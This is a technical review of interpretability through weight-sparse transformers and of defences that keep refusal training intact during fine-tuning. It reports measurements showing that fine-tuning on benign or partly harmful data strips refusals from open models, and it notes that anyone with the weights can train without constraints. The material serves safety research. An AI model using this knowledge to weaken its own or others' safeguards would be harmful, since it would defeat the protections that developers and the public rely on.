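| Quote detector, a neuron in the first MLP block | Positive for both types of opening quote | Provides the key that attention looks for |
| Quote-type classifier, another neuron in that block | Positive for a double quote, negative for a single quote | Provides the value that attention copies |
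| Query channel in a later attention head | About the same positive value at the final token every time | Matches the key at the opening quote |
| Output of that head | Positive or negative, depending on the quote type | Raises the score of the matching closing quote |

Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 8 and 20 other tokens each get 0. Softmax then gives the opening quote about 99 per cent of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head delivers about 0.99 or −0.99 to the final token, and the sign determines which quote the model predicts.

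The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. The other edges may matter in different contexts, so Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training data. One node in the attention output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Not every node had such a consistent meaning.

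### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which makes a long nested list look like a flat one.

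Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. The complete model, not just the circuit, did close them with one bracket instead of two. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists. This successful prediction is the best evidence that reading the weights can help predict behaviour on new inputs, because it came from the mechanism and concerned inputs outside the original task.

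Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work to understand. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The published explanation leaves out 59 further channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

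### The price of readable circuits

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, because those weights can be placed among more possible connections. More training text reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

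Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips multiply matrices in dense blocks, which an H100 does about 16 times faster than other arithmetic, but scattered zeros don't fit this method well. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an essay from the same team, calls the inefficiency terrible but says it is valuable to be certain that no hidden weak connections interfere with a circuit.

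Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model with most of its weights forced to zero. Keeping circuits readable at larger sizes remains difficult, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Is the circuit what the model really uses?

A pruning program that searches for any small set of nodes with a low loss may find one that works differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on children's stories. The main result mostly held up, in that sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks. On a third task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

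Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the correct word more than 95 per cent of the time. The corresponding task with "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes. The nonsense rule would not have helped the model during training, so pruning must have assembled the 30-node circuit from parts that served other purposes.

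Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the complete model still chose correctly 81 per cent of the time. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. These circuits were small and accurate on the original examples, but would have led a reader to predict the wrong behaviour for the complete model.

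Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their average activation, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. When discarded nodes were set to their averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. The criticism applies to the pruning method and does not show that sparse training fails. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests, which would replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes, not just the average.

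Cancellation can fool the simpler tests. Suppose deleting one node raises a score by 5 and deleting another lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter. A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary restore whichever deleted nodes do the most damage when restored. Restoring just one of the two would expose the problem.

The difficulty also arises in models that aren't sparse. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods on 14 tasks. Circuits with better faithfulness scores sometimes performed worse on examples that the search had not used.

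### Explaining one weight at a time

Without choosing a task, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed a single weight and found the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most. They then asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Restoring it there had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

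| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words "import" and "from". The gap between sparse and dense models is large, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some weights may have a clear role that is too complex for the short rules to express.

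### Connecting sparse models to existing ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP block. Part of the training ran inputs through the earlier blocks of one model and the later blocks of the other, and penalised any difference from the dense model's predictions.

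They then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from double to single and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. The bridges therefore connect some signals in the two models, but two successful changes do not show that both models compute their answers in the same way.

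*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the dense model and approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each intermediate value then depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and trained the non-zero values further, but they replaced only one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from competing methods, but these circuits describe the approximation, which can differ from the original model.

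*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead fine-tunes existing models so that each token attends to fewer others. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

Restricting the weights may not be necessary to make a model understandable. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the activations instead, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. In their small story-writing model, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that circuits built from the MLP neurons of ordinary models can be as sparse as those built from features that a separate network extracts. Their claim does not cover the attention and residual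 channels that Gao and colleagues also count.

None of the published circuits for weight-sparse models explains a refusal or a lie. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model with bridges on a narrow set of examples of such behaviour, which would need less computation than explaining everything a leading model does. But Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 forum post announcing the work, pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also warn that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

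## Limiting weight changes to preserve safety training during fine-tuning

Several methods limit how far, or in which directions, fine-tuning can move a language model's weights. They aim to let the model learn a new task without changing how it refuses harmful requests. Developers cannot simply freeze the connections responsible for refusal, because sparse circuits do not yet explain how a model refuses.

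### How harmless data weakens refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They first gave some copies of the models extra safety training, after which those copies refused every harmful request in a test set. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model answered before and after fine-tuning, which trained either all the weights or a low-rank adapter (LoRA).

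| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety training | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety training | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

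Llama's general ability also fell considerably, although Guo and colleagues describe this side effect as mild. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6 per cent in the released model to 55.0 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 examples and 28.0 per cent after 5,000. Guessing would give 25 per cent. With LoRA, the score never fell below 65 per cent. Part of the collapse in refusals may therefore reflect aggressive training that damaged the whole model.

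Harmless fine-tuning can destroy refusals, but whether it does depends on the model, the data and the training method. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned all the weights of two smaller models on 100 school mathematics problems. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while LLaMA-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, used LoRA to teach Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic. After 5,000 examples, the share of harmful requests it answered in one test rose only from 7 to 8 per cent. When 500 of the 5,000 examples were harmful, the share rose to 95 per cent.

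### Keeping changes along the alignment direction

Hsu and colleagues introduced Safe LoRA in 2024. It corrects an adapter after training and needs no extra data, only an aligned and an unaligned version of the model, such as the chat version and the base version it came from. For each weight matrix, their difference shows how safety training moved the weights:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

The columns of V span what Hsu and colleagues treat as the safe subspace. In its textbook form, projecting the adapter's change ΔW onto this subspace gives

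V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ ΔW

Suppose a layer has only two weights, and safety training moved them from (1, 1) to (4, 5). The change, V, is (3, 4). If fine-tuning adds (2, 1), the projection keeps the part along V, (1.2, 1.6), and removes the part at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). In a real model, the columns of V may span the whole space, and if they do, the exact formula removes nothing. The subspace therefore has to favour V's strongest directions. Safe LoRA applies the projection only to selected layers.

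AsFT, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2025, uses the same kind of weight difference during training. It adds a penalty on the part of the change at right angles to the alignment direction, (0.8, −0.6) in the example. Despite the penalty, the weights can still move that way if doing so reduces the task error enough.

Neither method limits movement backwards along the line. In the example, a change of (−3, −4) would return the weights to their unaligned values of (1, 1). This change lies entirely in the permitted subspace, so Safe LoRA would keep all of it and AsFT would not penalise it. Both methods rely on ordinary fine-tuning not pushing the weights in that direction.

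Wang and colleagues tested both on school mathematics, with one training example in ten replaced by a harmful one. Each cell gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved, then the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No constraint | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 7.0 | 81.7 / 94.5 | 73.7 / 44.5 | 80.5 / 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4 / 9.5 | 75.6 / 87.0 | 72.9 / 9.0 | 78.1 / 95.0 |
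| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.8 / 16.0 | 46.4 / 77.0 | 39.9 / 13.0 | 43.6 / 7.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.5 / 0.0 | 75.7 / 86.0 | 78.7 / 57.0 | 73.6 / 87.0 |

Safe LoRA preserved refusals only in the two Llama models, which ended up slightly worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. The two models that improved at mathematics complied with about half of the harmful requests. This suggests that the projection sometimes works by cancelling most of the fine-tuning. AsFT was just as erratic, and in Gemma it preserved neither the refusals nor the improvement in mathematics.

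### Protecting the weights that refusals depend on

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for safety and leave them unchanged. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, whereas removing a random 3 per cent had almost no effect. But they also reported that inexpensive fine-tuning could still undo the safety training even when they froze the critical weights.

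A frozen weight can fail because its input changes. If a weight of 2 receives an activation of 1, it contributes 2 to the next layer. If fine-tuning elsewhere changes the activation to −1, the same weight contributes −2. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, express this as a formula. When a layer's weights change by ΔW and its incoming activations by Δh, the result of the multiplication changes by approximately

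W₀ Δh + ΔW h₀

where W₀ and h₀ are the original values. Peng and colleagues conclude that limiting only the weights, or only the activations, is insufficient. For weights, the argument holds only if some of them remain free. On a fixed input, Δh can come only from weight changes in earlier layers, so a tight limit on every matrix would limit the activations too. It would also leave little room to learn.

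Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) constrains both weights and activations. To constrain the weights, it runs harmful prompts through the original model and records the activations entering the output matrix of each MLP block. It then finds the directions in which these activations stay close to zero, and confines every update to those directions. Suppose the harmful prompts produce only activations along (1, 0). An update that would add (0.3, 0.4) to a row of the matrix becomes (0, 0.4). The row's output then stays the same for the recorded activation (5, 0) and rises by 0.8 for a harmless activation of (1, 2). But it also rises by 0.4 for a new harmful prompt that produces (3, 1).

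To constrain the activations, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features. They identify features connected with refusal and, during fine-tuning, penalise any change in those features on harmful prompts.

They tested four models on sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics. Each cell gives the average percentage of harmful replies, followed by the average task accuracy.

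| Model | No constraint | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 / 85.0 | 18.9 / 78.1 | 10.8 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 / 87.2 | 17.6 / 73.8 | 9.8 / 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 / 85.8 | 33.7 / 74.3 | 24.2 / 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 / 90.7 | 29.5 / 86.4 | 10.1 / 91.6 |

SPPFT freezes the layers considered most important for safety. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with this method gave harmful replies 24.5 per cent of the time on average. When half the training examples were harmful, the rate on the sentiment task rose to 64.9 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for CWAC and 82.0 per cent with no constraint.

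Peng and colleagues also tested each half of CWAC separately. The weight projection alone did better than most competing methods, and adding the activation penalty improved the results further in all four models. However, after training on medical questions, Gemma gave harmful replies more often with CWAC (12.6 per cent of the time) than with AsFT (11.6 per cent).

The results also depended heavily on the learning rate. As Peng and colleagues raised it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, the rate of harmful replies with CWAC increased from 35 to 68 per cent, even though the projection was applied throughout. The projection bounds the change in what certain matrices compute, and only for activations like those recorded. The increase shows that it does not also bound how often the model gives a harmful reply.

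### Why damage might grow with the fourth power of time

Springer and colleagues argue that such constraints fail for a deeper reason. They measure safety by the probability the model gives to ideal replies, such as refusals, and damage by the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's replies to the same prompts. For small changes Δθ in the weights, the damage is approximately

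½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly the output probabilities react when the weights move in each direction. If F is large in only a few directions, only movement in those directions does much damage.

This would seem to make harmless fine-tuning safe. In a model with ten billion weights, a random update has on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length in any given set of 1,000 directions. But fine-tuning updates aren't random, and their direction changes during training. Springer and colleagues consider models that meet three conditions:

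1. Safety depends on a few directions, and the sharpness of F in each of them is at least λ.
2. The initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in these directions.
3. The loss is curved in such a way that training bends towards them.

Let g be the initial gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

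−t g + ½ t² H g

plus terms of order t³. The first term barely touches the sensitive directions, by the second condition. If H g has a component of length γ in them, the weights drift ½ γ t² in those directions. The damage is half the sharpness times the square of this distance:

½ λ (½ γ t²)² = λ γ² t⁴ / 8

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and the damage to safety is 50b², so λ is 100 and only b affects safety. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − 0.2ab. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first increases only a. But once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the loss, so training increases b too. After time t, a is about t and b is about 0.1t², so the damage is about 0.5t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

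Springer and colleagues use the t⁴ law to explain why safety can collapse so suddenly. The curve starts flat and then steepens, so the law describes a delay followed by acceleration. Early damage would be greater if updates pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, because it would then grow with t², which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small.

The main proof also assumes that the original model's safety behaviour is exactly optimal, although an appendix weakens this assumption. The result assumes smooth functions and plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, while developers use optimisers such as AdamW with finite steps. It applies only to an initial period of unspecified length.

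The proof also has a gap because it ignores a possible error of order t³, which can outweigh t⁴ when t is small. In the example, the weights that leave safety intact form a straight line, b = 0. If they instead form a curve, and the damage is 50(b − 0.1a²)², the three conditions still hold at the start and training follows the same path. But that path now runs almost exactly along the safe curve, so the damage at t = 1 is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5. An appendix partly deals with this case by requiring the bend to outweigh the rotation of the sensitive directions. The conclusion that damage is inevitable therefore depends on more than the three conditions.

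The experiments support parts of the argument. Springer and colleagues estimated F from the gradients for 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated it. They then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and calculated how much each total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, harmful data and bad medical or financial advice produced a larger overlap than ordinary data. Training on such advice can also cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes behaviour on unrelated subjects. The overlap was not unusually large for an ordinary-looking dataset that other researchers had selected to weaken safety, even though training on it made both models much more harmful.

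With LoRA, overlap was not clearly related to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which would make the original measurement of F less relevant. They did not measure γ or track damage over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

### Can a constraint at every step prevent the drift?

In the two-weight example, applying a projection only at the start would not stop the drift, because b is not moving yet. Applying it at every step would hold b at 0, which would prevent all the damage if the safe weights lie on the line b = 0.

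If the safe weights lie on the curve b = 0.1a², the same projection causes damage. The weight a still grows to t while b stays at 0, so the damage is 50(0.1t²)², or 0.5t⁴. Unconstrained training would have followed the safe curve almost exactly. To protect safety, the developer has to recalculate the sensitive direction as the weights move and let b change with a.

Springer and colleagues accept this exception, describing projection as a temporary solution unless developers keep updating it to track the sensitive directions. Their result therefore counts against fixed subspaces, but not against every constraint applied throughout training. CWAC computes its projection once, from the original model. The failures at high learning rates may have happened because the weights moved too far from where that projection was valid, but Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

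SaLoRA removes a fixed safety direction from the gradient at every step. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, tested it on Qwen-3.5-4B with mathematics data, half of which they had replaced with harmful examples. With SaLoRA, the model gave harmful replies to 66 per cent of test prompts, compared with 64 per cent without a defence. The direction may have become outdated during training, or may never have captured safety well enough.

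### Are the safety directions separate from the others?

Guo and colleagues offer a different account of how the sensitivity changes. For each weight matrix, they measured sharpness, which they define as the largest value of the Fisher information for refusals. Extra safety training lowered sharpness by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP block, although it continued to fall in the middle layers. In a comparable test, sharpness for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads to a refusal.

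The rise in sharpness could be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient with respect to a refusal token's score is 0.01 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. Fisher information depends on the square of the gradient, so this 50-fold increase alone could raise it 2,500-fold. This is probably only part of the explanation, because it does not account for the fall in sharpness in the middle layers.

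Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. But these activations contain the result of all earlier layers, and only a final normalisation and the calculation of token scores follow them, so copying them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

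The ease with which the refusals returned is better evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to 0 per cent. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered that share from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with the most safety training. Since a fixed phrase cannot teach the model which requests are harmful, much of that knowledge must have survived. For a developer who can retrain and test the model afterwards, this repair may be simpler than constraining the weights.

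These findings don't establish that safety has its own directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues argue in *Safety subspaces are not linearly distinct* (2025) that it doesn't. The Fisher measurements are compatible with their view. Guo and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each matrix accounted for an average of 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 per cent for science questions. Both abilities therefore depend on relatively few directions, and the two sets could largely overlap.

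If they are, a projection that protects refusals will also block useful learning. Choosing training data carefully has a similar limit. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After fine-tuning on these examples, Llama still answered between 53 and 71 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the method and the amount of earlier safety training.

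### Limiting changes in the outputs instead

Entesari and Fazlyab constrain the model's outputs on a set of safety examples and let the weights change in any way that respects this limit. For each example, they measure how much the log-probability of the desired reply has fallen since fine-tuning began. The fall may exceed 0.1, which is about a 10 per cent drop in the reply's probability, on at most 5 per cent of the examples.

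Limiting the share of failures is useful because a low average can hide a few severe ones, as it can in generalisation bounds. If the scores of ten replies out of 100 each fall by 0.9 and the rest do not change, the average fall is only 0.09.

Training needs a smooth quantity, so they replace the count of failures with

average of max(1 + β(D − τ), 0) ≤ α

where D is the fall for one example, τ is the threshold of 0.1, α is the permitted share of 0.05, and β is 10. With these values, the expression inside the brackets simplifies to 10D. The method therefore limits the average fall to 0.005, counting every improvement as zero. This is much stricter than the original requirement and does guarantee it, but it is still a limit on an average.

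At each training step, the program checks whether the planned update would use up the remaining allowance too quickly. If so, it subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to prevent this. Suppose the planned update is (1, 2), only the second coordinate harms safety, and the allowance permits an increase of 1. The corrected update is (1, 1). With no allowance left, it would be (1, 0). The program recalculates the harmful direction from the current weights, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed projection, but the recalculation roughly doubles the time per step. The guarantee requires exact gradients, but in practice the program estimates them from small batches.

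The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics, with half the training examples harmful. SafeGrad is another method that adjusts the gradient, which it does at each step where the gradient conflicts with staying close to the aligned model's outputs.

| Method | Harmful replies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No constraint | 63.7% | 63.3% |
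| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Safe LoRA and AsFT again preserved safety, but the model learned nothing. The chance constraint allowed some learning but still prevented most of the possible improvement, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across three runs. On sentiment and news classification, where the aligned model was already accurate, preserving safety conflicted far less with learning the task.

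Keeping a model close to its starting point is useful only if the starting point is good. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 55 per cent of test prompts before Entesari and Fazlyab's own alignment step, and to 79 per cent after it. The constraint worked as designed during fine-tuning and kept the rate at 78 to 79 per cent.

Wang and colleagues limited changes to an even smaller part of the output. They compared an aligned model with its base version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had increased most after alignment, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. Raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect. The test used only harmful requests, so it does not show whether the altered model would also refuse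 harmless ones.

During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, penalises the KL divergence between the new and the original model's predictions for these 50 tokens. The original model's predictions are a poor reference on harmful training examples, because it too becomes less likely to refuse when given the beginning of a harmful answer. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the original model makes when the user's request is left out of its input, mainly for the first few tokens of the reply.

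When one in ten fine-tuning examples was harmful, Qwen2.5-7B answered 29.5 per cent of harmful requests after training with PACT, compared with 44.5 per cent with Safe LoRA and 48.0 per cent with AsFT. The PACT-trained model solved 80.9 per cent of the mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, PACT reduced the share of harmful requests answered to zero, while mathematics accuracy rose from 73.4 to 75.8 per cent.

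Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens accounts for little of this success. In tests on news classification, the model answered 73.0 per cent of harmful requests with a penalty on all tokens and 69.0 per cent with the penalty restricted to the 50 tokens. Giving the most important tokens more weight lowered this to 51.5 per cent, and adding the predictions made without the user's request lowered it further to 10.5 per cent.

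These output constraints apply directly to the model's replies, which matter more to developers than a distance between matrices. But they cover only the prompts and tokens the developer chose, so developers have to test whether they work on new requests. All of the methods also require the person fine-tuning the model to choose to use them. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguards can train without any constraint.

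## Whether distance moved in weight space predicts change in behaviour

Limits on weight changes during fine-tuning rely on the assumption that a model will behave much as it did before if its weights have moved only a little. A network with two weights is enough to show that a small move can change behaviour a lot and that a large move can change it very little.

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by b. It refuses a request if the score is above 0.5 and complies otherwise. With a = b = 1, an input of 1 gives a score of 1, so the network refuses. If we multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10, the hidden value for that input becomes 10, but the score is still 1. The score is unchanged for every input, because ReLU(10x) is ten times ReLU(x). The weights have moved from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), a distance of about 9, but the network still computes the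 same function.

Lowering b from 0.1 to 0.04 then moves the weights by 0.06, about 150 times less, but the score falls to 0.4 and the network complies. In the original network, lowering b by the same 0.06 would have given a score of 0.94, and the network would still have refused.

The weights of a large network can change in many ways that leave its output the same. Multiplying an attention head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves every attention score unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, also changes the matrices but not the output. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that a measure based on changes in parameters can count an update as forgetting even when it loses no information.

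Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a pure rescaling, because the gradient never points along a direction that leaves the loss unchanged. These examples therefore don't show whether distance is useful for predicting how training changes behaviour.

### Predicting what a small network forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much of its earlier ability a model loses in fine-tuning. They compared candidates mostly on a three-layer network, which they could retrain hundreds of times. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, using 500 images for each task. In the digit task, any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at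 recognising clothing.

The digit task has many correct answers, so two networks can both solve it perfectly and still differ greatly in their outputs. In one version of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, the network could settle on any correct labels. Each method produced about 500 networks, including copies saved during training.

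The best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task. For one image it is

Σ p ln(p / q), summed over the possible labels

where p is the original network's probability for a label and q is the fine-tuned network's. If the original gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 and the fine-tuned network does the same, the divergence is 0. If the fine-tuned network instead gives 0.96 to the label 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four, the divergence is about 2.1, even though its answer is just as correct.

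Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve relating each quantity to forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Quantity measured | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the new outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
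| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Straight-line distance between the activations | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Weight distance has some predictive value here, since the spectral norm of the change accounts for more than half of the variation. But some networks moved far without forgetting, and others forgot after a small move. Surprisingly, Fisher weighting did no better than the spectral norm, even though it gives more weight to changes in sensitive directions and Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it on inputs from the earlier task. This may be because sensitivities measured at one point are reliable only for small moves. In the two-weight example, the sensitivities at (1, 1) predict that moving to (10, 0.1) will raise the score by 8.1, but the score stays the same.

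Counting how many weights changed was even less informative. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning alters only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the 16-bit number format, which rounds away very small updates. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, performance was identical but the updates were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

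They also tested whether reducing the KL divergence reduces forgetting. For each image, they found the mixture of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions and drew the training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the divergence deliberately.

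### Weaker results in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence on the new task gave an R² of 0.71. Their figures for weight distance come from the small network, so those figures do not show how much worse than KL divergence it would do in a language model.

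*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets. A straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on two collections of documents, invented news and biomedical texts. The table gives the correlation between the KL divergence on these documents and the loss of two abilities the models had before this training.

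| Model | Documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation rests on only six data points, and none is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which would require a correlation stronger than about 0.81 in either direction. In one case there was also little forgetting to predict, since Llama followed instructions exactly as well after ordinary fine-tuning on the biomedical texts as before. The results cast doubt on KL divergence as a general law of forgetting, but they don't establish that the relation ever reverses.

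A single fine-tuning run affects some abilities much more than others. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the news in the ordinary way, its score for following instructions fell from 80.7 to 65.8 per cent and its score on competition mathematics fell from 49.9 to 24.5. Its score on a set of varied reasoning problems fell only from 53.7 to 52.3. These scores all come from the same two models, so no single distance between them, in weights or in outputs, can explain why the mathematics score fell so much more than the general reasoning score.

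The largest losses were in the abilities most improved by post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Safety training is also part of this stage, so refusals may be similarly fragile, but the benchmarks did not test them.

The same experiment gives some support for restricting the weights. With a low-rank adapter, the model kept 75.9 per cent on instructions and 43.5 per cent on mathematics, compared with 69.8 and 27.6 per cent under a KL penalty. However, it answered only 35.6 per cent of questions about the news correctly, compared with 40.1 per cent under the penalty and 40.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model with the adapter may therefore have kept more partly because it learned less.

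### Where the outputs have to stay close

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence measured on an earlier task's inputs limits how much of that earlier ability a model loses. Keeping outputs close on the new task helps preserve the ability only if the two tasks' inputs are similar enough.

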